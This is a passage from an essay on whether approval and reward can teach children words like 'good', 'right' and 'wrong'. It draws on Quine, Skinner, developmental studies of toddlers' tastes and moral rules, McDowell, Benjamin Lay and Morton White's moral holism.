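A defender might reply that the toddlers handed over the broccoli for a reward: perhaps they remembered which food had made the woman smile and wanted to see her smile again. Repacholi and Gopnik considered this and doubted it, partly because the children seemed to find the disgusted face more entertaining than the happy one. If the reply is right, though, the child's reward would be the smile she hopes to get, and her cue would be the woman's earlier reaction to the broccoli. Her own pleasure in the food would play no part in her choice of bowl, so the reward would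 be separate from the similarity that guides her, as it is with 'red'. Reward could therefore still be a cause, and the finding counts only against the claim that a child's own pleasure is all she has to go on.

The experimenter avoided 'yummy' and 'yucky', in case some children understood them better than others. About 80 per cent of the 18-month-olds didn't yet say 'want' or any similar word, and the number of inner-state words a child had was unrelated to whether she chose the right food. So children seem to follow another person's tastes before they can talk about them.

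The study also bears on whether approval can train a child's tastes. Only three children changed their preference to broccoli after watching an adult enjoy it, and those three had already liked both foods. But the adult was a stranger who said "Mmm!" for only ten seconds, and years of family dinners could well have more effect.

A direct test of the account would use an invented word. An adult could say 'dax' with a neutral face while the child eats foods she likes, and again while visibly enjoying foods the child dislikes. If the child later says 'dax' only about foods she likes, she is doing what the account predicts. If she also says it about the adult's favourites, she has taken it to mean something that somebody likes.

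### Do toddlers really understand that tastes differ?

Hobbs and Spelke (2015) report that other researchers later found the older toddlers' success to be fragile. In *Probing the depth of infants’ theory of mind*, Poulin-Dubois and Yott (2018) gave 18-month-olds pairs of tasks meant to measure the same concept, such as desire, and found that a child's result on one task did little to predict her result on the other. If handing over broccoli showed a settled understanding of desire, the same child should also show that understanding on other tasks.

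Parents report this understanding at a later age than the laboratory findings suggest. Hoicka, Soy-Telli and colleagues (2021), in *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, asked parents whether their child understood that other people might like broccoli even if the child didn't. From more than a thousand reports, they estimated that half of children understand this by 28 or 29 months, close to the age at which Wellman and Bartsch heard children say it. Parents may miss an ability that a child rarely has reason to show. They may also apply a stricter standard than the laboratory test, since a child can pick the right bowl once without understanding anything general about people.

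However, the looking-time experiments in *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* (2018) suggest that even 13-month-olds who have seen what one person prefers don't expect a second person to prefer it too. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that 14-month-olds offer everyone crackers. Infants may find it easier to tell two strangers' tastes apart than to set aside their own, particularly when the crackers are in front of them.

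A deeper objection is that toddlers who pass the broccoli test may not understand that desires are subjective. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) describe a view, due mainly to the psychologist Josef Perner, that children under four don't yet see desires as belonging to a person's point of view and have only a notion of what is objectively desirable. Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues (2022), in *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs*, explain that such a child could still pass the test by thinking that broccoli is good for adults and crackers are good for children, much as rotten meat is good for hyenas.

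To decide between these views, researchers need to test desires that a child can't explain as good for that sort of creature, such as wicked ones. In earlier studies, children under four tended to say that someone who wanted to push another child off a swing, and succeeded, would feel bad afterwards. This fits Perner's view, since a child who thinks only about what is desirable can't see what the pusher has to be happy about. But those questions were about emotions, which adds a step. Schünemann and colleagues asked children only what the character wanted. Children found wicked desires no harder than ordinary ones, and did better with both than with false beliefs. The researchers conclude that children understand subjective desires first. Poulin-Dubois (2025), in the survey *Theory of Mind in Childhood*, also describes gradual progress from understanding basic desires to understanding false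 beliefs.

The account of 'good' faces some difficulty on either view. A toddler who thinks broccoli is good for adults has a notion of goodness that depends on who is eating, and she applies it to a food she would spit out. Perner's toddler may even have a notion closer to Geach's 'good', which needs a noun to complete its meaning, than to 'pleasant to me'.

How children get this far is less clear. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas and colleagues (2014) developed a mathematical model of Repacholi and Gopnik's suggestion that a child treats conflicts between people's choices as evidence that their tastes differ. In this model, a child could start by assuming that everyone likes what she likes, and drop that assumption after enough people have turned down her crackers. She would learn this by watching, whether or not anyone rewarded her.

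### What parents approve of

There is good evidence that adults' reactions affect the sounds babies make. In 2003, Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West asked mothers of eight-month-olds to smile at, move closer to and touch their babies. One group of mothers did this immediately after the baby babbled, and the other did it just as often but at times unrelated to the babbling. The babies in the first group began to make more speech-like sounds. This result is close to what Quine took from Skinner and supports reward as a cause of the change, although the babies weren't yet using words for anything.

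The best-known study of children who already talk is by Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon (1970). They used recordings of three American children, whom researchers call Adam, Eve and Sarah, at home with their parents. They compared the sentences that parents approved with remarks such as 'That's right' with those that parents rejected. Approval depended on whether the child had said something true, and they found no sign that it depended on grammar. When Eve said 'He a girl' about her mother, her mother agreed. Adam's sentence about Walt Disney coming on television on Tuesday was grammatical, but it was corrected because the programme was on another day. Brown and Hanlon remarked that this training should produce adults who speak truthfully but ungrammatically, whereas the usual result is closer to the opposite.

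Brown and Hanlon's result is encouraging for Quine's account of 'red', which needs parents who react to whether the scarf is red. It helps less with 'good'. If a child is enjoying a tomato that her mother dislikes and calls it 'good', a mother who approves only of true remarks must first decide whose pleasure makes the remark true, and the result doesn't show which she will choose.

It also counts against reward as the source of much of what Nora has to learn. To say 'If the soup is good, I'll have two bowls', she needs grammar that, on this evidence, her parents' approval did not teach her. This gives some support to Chomsky's argument that children know more than anyone has trained them to say.

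Later researchers found that parents do respond to grammar, but in subtler ways. Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and her colleagues reported in 1984 that mothers of two-year-olds repeated about a fifth of their children's ungrammatical sentences, often correcting the mistake, and only about an eighth of the grammatical ones. Gary Marcus objected in 1993 that such signals are too unreliable. He calculated that a child would need to repeat the same sentence more than 85 times to be sure from the replies that it was wrong. Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark (2003) found that adults often rephrased children's errors, and that children noticed and took up the corrections. Even if Chouinard and Clark are right, a parent who answers 'He a girl' with 'Yes, she's a girl' is agreeing with the child while showing her how to say it.

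Children can also learn words that nobody is teaching them. Nameera Akhtar and her colleagues showed in 2001 that children of about two and a half learned a new word as well when they overheard one adult say it to another as when an adult said it to them. No adult had reacted to the child's own attempts at the word. This counts against Skinner's version of the theory, at least as a claim about how all words begin. Quine could reply that by this age the child already learns by mimicry and finds it pleasant to talk as others do. But if children learn 'good' through the pleasure of conforming, they learn every other word in the same way, and reward was supposed to have a special role in learning 'good'.

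### Disputes about cookies and disputes about facts

When Nora says "No, it isn't" to someone who calls a thing "good", she may only be applying what she learned from words like "red". If so, we would expect young children to treat disputes about taste like disputes about fact at first, and to learn the difference later.

In 1990, John Flavell and his colleagues found that three-year-olds could accept quite easily that somebody else thought a cookie was yucky when they themselves thought it was yummy. The same children found it much harder to accept that somebody held a false belief about a matter of fact. So children appear to treat tastes as a special case very early, which is evidence against the suggestion that they carry over a lesson from 'red' and make exceptions later.

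But accepting that Tom thinks the cookie is yucky is different from judging that Tom is right. Cecilia Wainryb and her colleagues (2004) studied that kind of judgment in children aged five, seven and nine. They described pairs of people who disagreed and asked whether only one of them could be right or both could. The children generally said that only one could be right about a fact, but were much readier to say that both could be right about a taste. They treated moral disagreements more like factual ones. So the children made roughly the distinction that Kölbel thought teachers convey through what they correct, though the study doesn't show whether they learned it from correction.

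In a survey, Hoicka and colleagues asked parents a question somewhere between liking and judging: whether a child who thinks dogs are the best animal understands that her sister thinks cats are. Half of children understand this at about 34 or 35 months, some six months after they understand that other people may like broccoli. If 'best' meant only 'what I like most', we might expect children to understand both at the same age. But the gap could instead arise because the question about animals is about what people think and the one about broccoli is about what they like, and children generally understand 'think' later than 'like'.

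Children may understand one part of such disputes before they can speak. In an experiment from *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction*, nine-month-olds watched two hands while a screen hid whoever they belonged to. One hand put three blocks in a line and reached for a fourth, but the other hand stopped it. The screen then rose to show either one person or two. The researchers conclude that infants expect a single person not to work against her own goals. An infant with this expectation already has some sense that conflicting goals belong to different people, which is much of what Stevenson meant by disagreement in attitude.

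Wittgenstein took a similar view in his lecture. A student, Casimir Lewy, suggested that if his landlady called a picture lovely and he called it hideous, they didn't contradict each other. Wittgenstein answered that in a sense they did, because she dusts the picture carefully and often looks at it, while he wants to throw it in the fire. A child could see that conflict without understanding either word, but seeing it would not teach the child that both people might be right.

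### Words without the experience

If children don't learn the rest of what 'good' means from pleasure, they may learn it from how other people use the word in sentences. Researchers can see how much people learn from sentences by studying speakers who lack the experience that a word seems to require.

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a girl they called Kelli, who had been blind from soon after birth, and described her in *Language and Experience* (1985). By age three she used 'look' and 'see' sensibly. When told to look up, she raised her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children turned their faces to the ceiling. When told she could touch an object but not look at it, she tapped it lightly, and when told to look at it, she explored it with her fingers. She knew that her mother looked with her eyes. She also learned that colour words apply to physical objects and not to ideas, though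 she couldn't tell what colour an object was.

To find out how Kelli could have learned this, Landau and Gleitman examined what her mother said to her. Her mother often said 'look', 'give' and 'hold' when an object was within reach, so Kelli couldn't have told these words apart from the scenes alone, but she could have from the sentences. For example, people say 'look at' something or 'look to see whether' something is so, but 'give' can't take a 'whether' clause.

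Adults who have been blind since birth have detailed knowledge of words for seeing, light and colour. In 2019 Marina Bedny and her colleagues asked blind and sighted people to rate how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning, such as 'peek' and 'stare' or 'sparkle' and 'glow'. The two groups gave nearly the same ratings. Judy Kim, Bedny and others (2021) found that blind people agreed less than sighted people about the colours of particular things, but that the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. For example, both thought two fruits of the same kind were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations of why.

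These studies count against the idea that a learner must have the relevant experience before she can learn how a word works. They don't count against learning from reward, since Kelli's family presumably encouraged her to talk, as other families do. They also don't show that a child can learn a word from sentences alone, without any experience, because Kelli's 'look' was tied to what she did with her hands.

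'Good' also appears in sentences where 'red' doesn't. Syrup can be good *for* a cough and a child can be good *at* climbing, but 'red' isn't used with 'for' or 'at' in this way. A child who noticed this could work out that 'good' has to do with purposes and performances without first having enjoyed the syrup. If Nora never came to like olives, she could still learn that a good one is firm and not too salty, that people disagree about them, and that her mother is worth asking. But with an unfamiliar jar and no one to ask, she would be much like Kelli with a scarf. She would know what sort of thing makes the word apply, but she couldn't tell by tasting whether these olives were good.

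## Can approval teach moral words?

Nora has one biscuit left and Tom has none. She gives him half, and her father says, 'That was the right thing to do.' She would rather have eaten the whole biscuit, so she can't learn from her own pleasure that 'right' applies. Doing the right thing often has a downside for a child, such as missing a turn on the swing or being told off for an honest answer. If reward teaches her the word, the reward has to come from other people's approval.

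'Right' is more like 'red' than like 'good' said of a pear, because the reward for saying the word is separate from what makes it apply. When Nora learned 'red', she went by the colour, and her father's clapping rewarded her for saying the word. With 'right', she should go by some feature of the act, and his approval is again a separate reward. But that feature is harder to identify. Sharing a biscuit, owning up to breaking a bowl and waiting for a turn don't look alike, and none of them is much fun. The most obvious thing they have in common is that her father approves of them. If she goes by that, his pleasure is both the reward and what the acts have in common, as her own pleasure was with 'good', and she will call 'right' whatever pleases him. To learn more than this, she has to notice some other likeness among the acts.

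Approval can train Nora both to share and to say that sharing is right. Saying so is much easier, because she can do it while keeping the last biscuit for herself.

### How means become ends

Quine's 1978 essay on moral values is mainly about how people come to care about acts, and only indirectly about moral words. According to Alican's *Quine on Ethics* (2021), Quine starts from people's natural likes and dislikes and holds that all their other values develop from these through learning. A child who learns that one sort of event tends to lead to another that she prizes may come to prize the first sort for itself. Quine calls this the transmutation of means into ends and uses it to explain moral training.

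As a toddler, Nora might find that her father's smile often comes before a story and his frown before the end of a game. She might begin to like the smile whether or not a story follows. If she then finds that sharing brings the smile, she might eventually be pleased to have shared even when he is out of the room.

The same process could make someone fond of a kitchen or a bus route, so Quine needs to say which values are moral. Alican reports that Quine finds no single mark of moral values except that they are somehow irreducibly social. Caring about a neighbour's welfare is a moral value, unlike a taste for peanut brittle. Quine divides moral values into altruistic ones, which a person attaches to other people's satisfactions regardless of what she gets out of them, and ceremonial ones, which she attaches to the practices of her society. Grabarczyk (2004), in *Od bodźca do moralności* ('From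 Stimulus to Morality'), repeats two of Quine's examples. A religious Jew acts morally in refusing pork, but not in refusing stale oysters. A Christian who does good works with a future reward in mind isn't acting morally. By that standard, Nora isn't acting morally either as long as she shares only for the smile.

Quine also gives an example of the moral use of 'good', in an entry on altruism from his book *Quiddities*, which Patheos reprints. A landlady calls her student lodgers good boys, though she knows that they gamble, curse, drink and drive dangerously. He takes her to mean just that they are reasonably altruistic. If so, 'good' said of a person describes something fairly definite, and a child could learn it by noticing which people her elders call good. (The other drivers on the road might dispute 'reasonably'.)

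Alican explains that Quine expects people to differ less about morals than about food or art because society presses everyone to conform in morals and penalises those who don't, while it leaves tastes mostly alone. Some moral differences remain because households reward and punish in different proportions and for different ends, and the differences between cultures are wider. Quine also held that ethics is methodologically weaker than science, but that claim concerns how people justify moral judgments, not how they acquire them.

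He explains moral learning only partly by reward. He allows that parents may teach both altruistic and ceremonial values by precept, without any identifiable reward or punishment, and he leaves open whether people are born with some sympathy for others. Given these allowances, much of a child's moral education could take place without the reward he uses to explain it.

Grabarczyk, who is broadly on Quine's side, asks why means should turn into ends in morality when they often fail to do so elsewhere. Many Poles speak warmly of the live carp in the bathtub before Christmas Eve because it always ends up as carp in jelly, but they don't come to value the live carp as an end in itself. He also doubts that moral training finishes in childhood, since an adult who gives away the last cake still gets thanked for it. If everyone were completely indifferent to good and bad conduct, he asks, wouldn't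 good conduct die out, as other trained responses do when the rewards stop? His own answer is conscience, which he describes as a set of acquired bodily reactions, such as a pounding heart or a stomach ache after doing wrong and a feeling of satisfaction after doing right. Someone who has these reactions can reward and punish herself when nobody is looking.

### What happens when the rewards stop

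The psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) published something like a small version of Grabarczyk's experiment, with 20-month-olds, though four years earlier he had thought nobody could run it. An adult dropped things and reached for them without success, and the child could pick them up and hand them over. One group of children received a small cube for helping, which they could use to make an attractive toy jingle. The adult thanked and praised a second group, and didn't react to a third. Then the adult stopped giving rewards and praise but kept dropping things.

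The children who got cubes helped in only about half of the later trials, while the other two groups helped in more than four out of five. If reward made children value helping for its own sake, the children who got cubes should have helped at least as readily as the others. Psychologists call this pattern the overjustification effect. A person who is rewarded for something she already liked doing may come to treat the reward as her reason for doing it, and stop doing it when the rewards end.

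Each group had only about a dozen children, and those who had been getting cubes may simply have been disappointed when no cube came. But Julia Ulber, Katharina Hamann and Tomasello (2016) found a similar effect on a different behaviour, sharing, in 96 three-year-olds. Children who had received a material reward for sharing equally were later less willing to share at a cost to themselves than children who had received praise or nothing.

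Praise, the kind of approval Quine's account needs, did not do the damage that the material rewards did in either study. Audun Dahl and colleagues (2017) found that it can even increase helping among younger infants. They gave simple helping tasks to 69 infants aged 13 to 18 months, and encouraged and praised half of them. Among those under 15 months, the encouraged infants helped about twice as often as the others, and went on helping more for several trials after the encouragement ended. The encouragement made no difference to the older infants. This is roughly what one would expect if approval can turn an act into something a child does for its own sake, but only in the first months of helping. The older infants, and the 20-month-olds who helped an adult who gave them no reaction, already seemed to have their own reason to help.

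These children were learning to help, or declining to, before most of them could call helping 'good'. A child who helps gladly still has to learn which acts the word covers.

### Skinner's translation of 'should'

Skinner said more than Quine about what moral words mean. In a line from *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Skinner's Quote of the Day* (2021), he says that good things are positive reinforcers. The things people call bad are negative reinforcers, which reward us when we escape or avoid them. He translates 'You should read *David Copperfield*' as 'You will be reinforced if you read *David Copperfield*'. He takes 'You should tell the truth' to mean that, if other people's approval reinforces you, telling the truth will bring you reinforcement.

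On this view, 'should' introduces a forecast. *Values and the Scientific Culture of Behavior Analysis* (Ruiz and Roche, 2007) illustrates this with traffic rules. Someone who says drivers should follow them is referring indirectly to the police, tickets and accidents, so figures for tickets and accidents are evidence for what she says. Moral words are also part of the training. Skinner wrote that 'Good!' and 'Bad!' eventually become social reinforcers in their own right (*Cumulative Record*, Chapter 22, B. F. Skinner Foundation), so Nora's father can then reward her with 'Good!' alone.

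In a review that chomsky.info (1971) reprints, Chomsky objects that this translation stretches 'reinforcement' beyond its laboratory meaning, a charge he had made against Skinner before. Someone who takes the advice to read *David Copperfield*, loves it and never opens it again has had good advice but no reinforcement in the laboratory sense. Chomsky concludes that Skinner probably means only that the reader will enjoy the book, in which case the technical word is no more precise than the ordinary one it replaces. He also invites readers to specify which stimuli make up 'approval', which he says Skinner always avoids doing. A smile, a nod and a tactful silence have little in common physically, so a child must already understand a good deal about people before approval can reward her.

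Rottschaefer (1982), in *Psychological Foundations of Value Theory*, thinks critics misread Skinner when they equate reinforcement with pleasure. On his reading, nutritious food is reinforcing because it keeps the body working well, whether or not it tastes nice. He uses this to answer the objection that if hurting people reinforces a sadist, then hurting people seems to be good, at least for him. Rottschaefer replies that Skinner's science is concerned with what reinforces human beings in general and helps them survive, so what reinforces one sadist doesn't determine what is good. Staddon, however, in *Values*, describes Skinner as wavering between an evolutionary account and the claim that values are just reinforcers.

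Whichever he meant, the forecast about approval can come true even when the moral advice is bad. Suppose Nora's friends would cheer if she tripped Tom up, and she cares a lot about that. By the same pattern, 'You should trip Tom up' is then correct. Her father would say that she shouldn't, even if he knew about the cheers. He might also say that she should own up about the bowl even if nobody would otherwise find out and owning up would only get her into trouble. Skinner could say that her father's approval counts for more than her friends', but he would need something other than approval to explain why.

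### One set of reprimands, three meanings

Suppose Nora is learning the word 'wrong'. She hits Tom, bites a cousin and pushes Tom off the swing, and each time her father looks cross and says 'That's wrong!' He dislikes all three acts, the house rules forbid them, and each one hurts someone. So by 'wrong' he could mean 'what I dislike', 'what is forbidden here' or 'what hurts someone'.

More lessons of this kind won't help her. If she begins by thinking the three meanings equally likely, each will still have a probability of one in three however many reprimands she receives, because she would expect the same reprimands under all three. She needs cases in which the three meanings would lead her to expect different responses.

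| Test case | If 'wrong' means 'what Dad dislikes' | If it means 'what is forbidden here' | If it means 'what hurts someone' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora whistles at breakfast. Her father can't stand it, but there is no rule against it and it does no harm. | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Nora wears shoes in her grandmother's house. Her grandmother forbids it, but her father doesn't mind and it does no harm. | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
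| Nora teases a shy boy until he cries. Her father finds it funny, and there is no rule against it. | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |

If one of these three meanings is correct, the whistling and the shoes are enough to identify it, since each meaning gives a different pair of answers. But a child who had learned to apply 'wrong' only to hitting, biting and pushing would also answer 'not wrong' to both. The teasing case distinguishes her from a child who has understood that these acts are wrong because they hurt people.

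The first meaning, 'what Dad dislikes', is the hardest to rule out. If Nora's father only ever reprimands what he dislikes, none of his reprimands can count against it. He would have to say something like 'I hate your whistling, but there's nothing wrong with it', or admit that he was wrong to laugh when the shy boy cried. In both cases he uses 'wrong' in a way that goes against his own reaction, which a parent who taught by reaction alone would never do.

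None of the three meanings is quite what adults mean. A nurse who vaccinates Nora hurts her but does nothing wrong. 'What hurts someone for no good reason' comes closer, but a child can use that definition only if she already knows which reasons are good.

### If the teacher said it was all right

The American psychologist Elliot Turiel argued that children distinguish early between moral rules, such as not hitting, and conventions, such as not calling a teacher by her first name. To test this, an interviewer asks children whether an act would still be wrong if no rule forbade it or if someone in charge allowed it. Like the teasing case, this question separates "what is forbidden here" from "what hurts someone".

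Judith Smetana (1981) interviewed 44 nursery school children aged about two and a half to nearly five. She showed them pictures of ten misdeeds. Some were moral, such as hitting, shoving and taking another child's apple, and some were conventional, such as not sitting on the rug at story time or not saying grace before a snack. At every age the children judged the moral misdeeds more serious and were more likely to say they would be wrong even if the school had no rule against them. In a later study with Judith Braeges (1990), children just over two didn't yet draw the distinction, but by about three and a half they drew it on most of the study's measures.

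Weston and Turiel (1980) told children aged five to eleven about one school that allowed pupils to hit each other and another that allowed them to take their clothes off. Most of the children accepted that a school could allow undressing, but not that it could allow hitting. Nucci (1986) asked Amish teenagers what would follow if God had made no rule about working on Sunday, and all of them said working on Sunday would then be all right. When he asked the same about hitting, more than 80 per cent said it would still be wrong.

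So by about the age of four, most children take 'wrong' to mean more than 'what the people in charge disapprove of'. We can't tell from the interviews how they learned this. Their parents may have taught them by precept, telling them that hitting is wrong whatever anybody says. Nucci and Turiel (1978) found another possible source when they watched children in nursery schools. Mostly adults reacted when a child broke a convention, but other children, often the victim, also reacted when a child hit somebody or took something. If Nora hits Tom, her father frowns and Tom cries. If she wears her shoes indoors, her father frowns but nobody cries, so Tom's crying helps her tell the two kinds of rule apart.

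These results only partly fit Quine's account. He counts a religious Jew's refusal to eat pork as moral, but Turiel's test would probably put the rule against pork in the same class as the rule about Sundays, since believers may think it holds only because God made it. Quine could reply that he is describing what people value for its own sake, and that someone can care deeply about a rule she thinks could have been different.

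### Flogging, then and now

Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007) suspected that the findings depended on the examples. Earlier researchers had asked mostly about harms that children do to each other in playgrounds, so Kelly and colleagues asked adults online about other kinds of harm. In one story, an officer on a cargo ship gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on watch. About half of the participants said this was all right three hundred years ago, when it was legal and almost everyone thought it proper, but only a small minority said so about an officer who did the same today. In another story, far more people accepted the physical abuse of soldiers during a training exercise when the Pentagon permitted it than when the Pentagon had banned it. For these harms, the approval of authorities and of society did seem to matter.

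Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza (2009) replied that people judge an act wrong regardless of authority when they think it treats somebody unjustly or violates a basic right, not simply because it causes harm. Someone who accepts the flogging may believe that the sailor endangered the whole crew by being drunk on watch, and that he knew the penalty when he signed on. That person has the same idea of wrongness as someone who condemns the flogging, but disagrees about whether it was unjust. Some participants who called the flogging 'OK' may also have meant that the officer wasn't to blame, because he couldn't have been expected to know better.

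Daniel Fessler and colleagues (2015) asked people in seven societies, including California and villages in Fiji and Ecuador, to judge stories about harmful acts. People judged an act less severely if it had happened long ago or far away, or if an important person had said it wasn't wrong. Piazza and Sousa (2016) answered that most people had still called the acts wrong and had only judged them less harshly.

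Another problem is that people also condemn some harmless acts. Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) told people in Brazil and the United States about acts that were offensive but did no harm, such as a family eating its pet dog after a car had killed it. Many people, particularly the poorer ones, said such acts would be wrong even in a country where they were the custom. So a child may grow up to call harmless things wrong everywhere, and to excuse some serious harms because people at the time approved of them.

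Together, the studies make it unlikely that 'wrong' just means 'what people here disapprove of', and about as unlikely that it just means 'what hurts someone'. Sousa and his colleagues may well be right that injustice fits better, but then Nora has to learn what makes an act unjust, which is no easier to point to than what makes it wrong.

### What do unfair acts have in common?

Over one summer, Nora's parents tell her that four things are unfair. She takes the bigger slice. Her cousin changes the rules of a game when he is losing. A teacher keeps the whole class in because one boy threw a shoe. An aunt gives Nora and Tom a coin each for weeding, although only Nora did the work. The shares are unequal in the first case, but in the last they are unfair because they are equal.

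The philosopher John McDowell used cases like this in 'Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following' (1981). His opponents held that a moral concept has two separable parts, a description that anybody could apply and an attitude towards whatever fits it. If they were right, an outsider who didn't share the attitude, or even understand its point, could still learn to pick out unfair acts, much as Quine's colour-blind man learns to pick out red things. McDowell doubted that the outsider always could, because the acts that fall under a moral concept may share no distinguishing feature that can be described without evaluative words. In that case the outsider wouldn't know how to judge a new act, however many examples he had collected. Insiders can judge it because they understand the point of caring about fairness.

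This bears on Quine's theory of learning, which requires a learner to find the new case similar to the old ones. A child learning 'red' can see that red things are alike. If McDowell is right, a child learning 'unfair' can't see or hear what unfair acts have in common, and approval attached to each example can't show her either. She has to come to care about some of the things her teachers care about. Perhaps children can do this early because they are born caring about many of these things, since a toddler given the smaller slice rarely needs to be taught why someone would object.

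Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected in 'Ethical Particularism and Patterns' (2000) that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new ones. If the examples had no pattern describable in non-evaluative terms, this agreement would be a mystery, because a brain can work only with what such terms describe. The pattern must exist, though it may be too complicated for anyone to write down. A follower of McDowell could accept that some enormous description happens to cover all and only the unfair acts, and still deny that anyone learns 'unfair' by following it.

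Simon Blackburn, replying to McDowell in 1981, compared moral words to 'funny'. The things people laugh at may have nothing in common apart from the laughter, and nobody concludes that jokes share a special property that only the amused can see. On his view, our reaction is what groups such things together. The reward account also relies on reactions, but if Nora groups unfair acts by a reaction, she must be able to have it before her parents speak, or she couldn't apply the word to a new case herself. The reaction would have to be her own indignation, which their approval could at most encourage or redirect.

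On all three positions, approval helps Nora learn 'unfair' only in the way clapping helped her learn 'red', by showing her which of the similarities she can already see goes with the word.

### The reformer

In the 1730s, many of the leading Quakers in and around Philadelphia owned slaves, which both the law and the Quaker meeting allowed. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who had kept a shop in Barbados, where he saw planters starve and beat the people they enslaved, told his neighbours that owning slaves was a sin. He published a book against slaveholders in 1737. At a meeting the following year, he ran a sword through a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice, spattering the slaveholders near him, and the Quakers disowned him.

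If 'wrong' means 'forbidden here', Lay was mistaken to call slavery wrong, because the rules allowed it. He was also mistaken if 'wrong' means 'what people here disapprove of' and the people are the free Quakers of Philadelphia. The people they enslaved did not share the general approval, but no one counted their views. Skinner's definitions have the same problem. Ruiz and Roche quote his statement that what a group calls good is what its members find reinforcing, and he accepted that what is good in one culture may not be good in another. He also judged whole cultures by whether they survive, and admitted that in some circumstances a group will survive only if large numbers of its members submit to slavery. By that measure, whether Lay was right would depend on whether Pennsylvania needed slavery to survive.

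Lay thought slavery was wrong whether or not Quakers would ever say so. The Philadelphia Quakers did forbid their members to own slaves in 1776, 17 years after his death, but when Lay called slavery wrong, he was not predicting their approval. If they had never changed their minds, he would have concluded that they were still sinning.

Grabarczyk's account of conscience explains how Lay held out for so long, because a man who can reward and punish himself doesn't need his neighbours' good opinion. It doesn't explain why slavery troubled Lay's conscience but not theirs. They had all learned from much the same people to call beating and stealing wrong, and they had all heard that they should treat others as they would wish to be treated. Lay saw that what he had watched in Barbados was like the things he had learned to call wrong, and he extended the word to it, as a child extends 'red' from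 a ball to a scarf.

A child who keeps calling a lemon red after everybody says no hasn't learned the word "red". Lay kept calling slavery wrong for more than twenty years while everybody said no, but nobody thought he had misunderstood the word "wrong". The slaveholders threw him out because they understood what he meant.

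## Can anything outside our moral standards show a moral judgment to be wrong?

Most people today would say that Benjamin Lay was right about slavery and his neighbours were wrong. It is less clear what could have shown the neighbours this in 1737. If Lay had told them a barn was on fire, they could have gone to look. But he told them that owning slaves was a sin, and every day they could look at the people they owned and see nothing they took for a sin.

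A child who learns moral words from approval has a similar difficulty. Suppose Nora's father tells her that sticks sink. She throws one into a pond and sees it float, so she knows he is wrong. Now suppose he teaches her that it is wrong to tell a teacher about a bully, and frowns whenever she does. If only other people's reactions can correct her, she has to wait for someone who approves of telling, and even then she can't tell which of the two is the better teacher. To find out, she needs a check on moral judgments that doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

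### Testing a prediction and judging an act

Quine thought that ethics lacks the kind of check that science has, and in his 1978 essay he called this its 'methodological infirmity'. A scientist predicts an event and sees whether it happens, and her theory can't make it happen. Someone with a moral code can also observe what people do, but Quine complained that 'we can judge the morality of an act only by our moral standards themselves' (quoted in Sinclair 2011, *Morton White’s Moral Pragmatism*).

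Alican divides the complaint into four parts, about evidence, justification, truth and objectivity, and traces all of them to observation. People observe an act and then form an opinion about its morality, he says, but they never observe that it is immoral. The part about truth relies on two old theories. On a correspondence theory, a belief is true if it matches the facts, and on a coherence theory, it is true if it fits with other beliefs. Quine held that scientists keep some claim to correspondence because they can observe things, while ethics has only coherence. He thought it a bitter irony that people can be more objective about useless topics than about good and evil.

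The philosopher Roger Gibson, who defended Quine, illustrated the contrast with two disputes, which Machado retells in the Portuguese article *Quine, Flanagan e a base metodológica da ética*. In the first, two scientists disagree about whether a container holds acid. One of them puts litmus paper in it and the paper turns red, which settles the dispute. In the second, two people disagree about whether someone acted immorally. They may disagree only about what kind of act it was, or only about whether acts of that kind are immoral. On this view, the independent course of nature can't settle either kind of moral disagreement.

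Facts do seem able to show a moral judgment to be wrong when people share their moral standards. If Nora and Tom both think stealing is wrong, and disagree about whether their cousin stole a scooter, a receipt with his name on it may settle the matter, but only because they already agree about stealing. If Tom thinks it is fine to steal from rich people, no document about the scooter will change his mind about that.

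Quine allowed that science can help ethics. People value many acts as means to something else, and science can show whether the means work. Suppose Nora's grandfather says that parents ought to smack children who lie, because it makes them honest. If he learned that children whose parents smack them lie just as often and hide it better, he would have a reason to give up the rule. Quine described this as reducing some values causally to others, and his main example was utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much they add to people's welfare. But the finding would give the grandfather that reason only because he values honesty. If someone asks why he values it, he can name a further end, and then another, until he reaches something he values for its own sake. Quine concluded that some ultimate ends must remain unreduced and therefore unjustified.

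Machado reports that Quine thought people fortunately agree about most ultimate ends once they have identified them. When they don't, he didn't recommend tolerating everything, since somebody's values might permit gratuitous torture. Instead, he drew on Stevenson's account of emotive meaning and suggested relying on the emotional force of words like 'good' and 'bad'. In an extreme case, people could fight for a threatened end if it mattered more than the harm of fighting. These methods can change an opponent's mind or stop him, but they don't test whether he was wrong.

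### The mother and the litmus paper

Morton White, once Quine's colleague at Harvard, thought that Quine had overlooked a kind of evidence. His reply starts from Quine's own holism, the view that people test beliefs in groups and not one at a time. White imagines a scientist who expects litmus paper to look red and sees green. She derived her prediction from several beliefs, so she knows that she has to revise something, but not what. She may give up her hypothesis about the liquid, or decide that somebody mislabelled the bottle or that the lamp made the paper look the wrong colour. In principle, she could even revise the law of logic that she used to derive the prediction.

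White thought people could test moral beliefs in the same way, with a feeling in place of the colour. Sinclair sets out White's main example, in which a woman has ended a pregnancy. Slightly simplified, the reasoning is:

1. Nobody ought to take a human being's life.
2. The mother ended the life of the fetus she was carrying.
3. Any living fetus that a woman carries is a human being.
4. So the mother took a human being's life.
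5. So she did something she ought not to have done.

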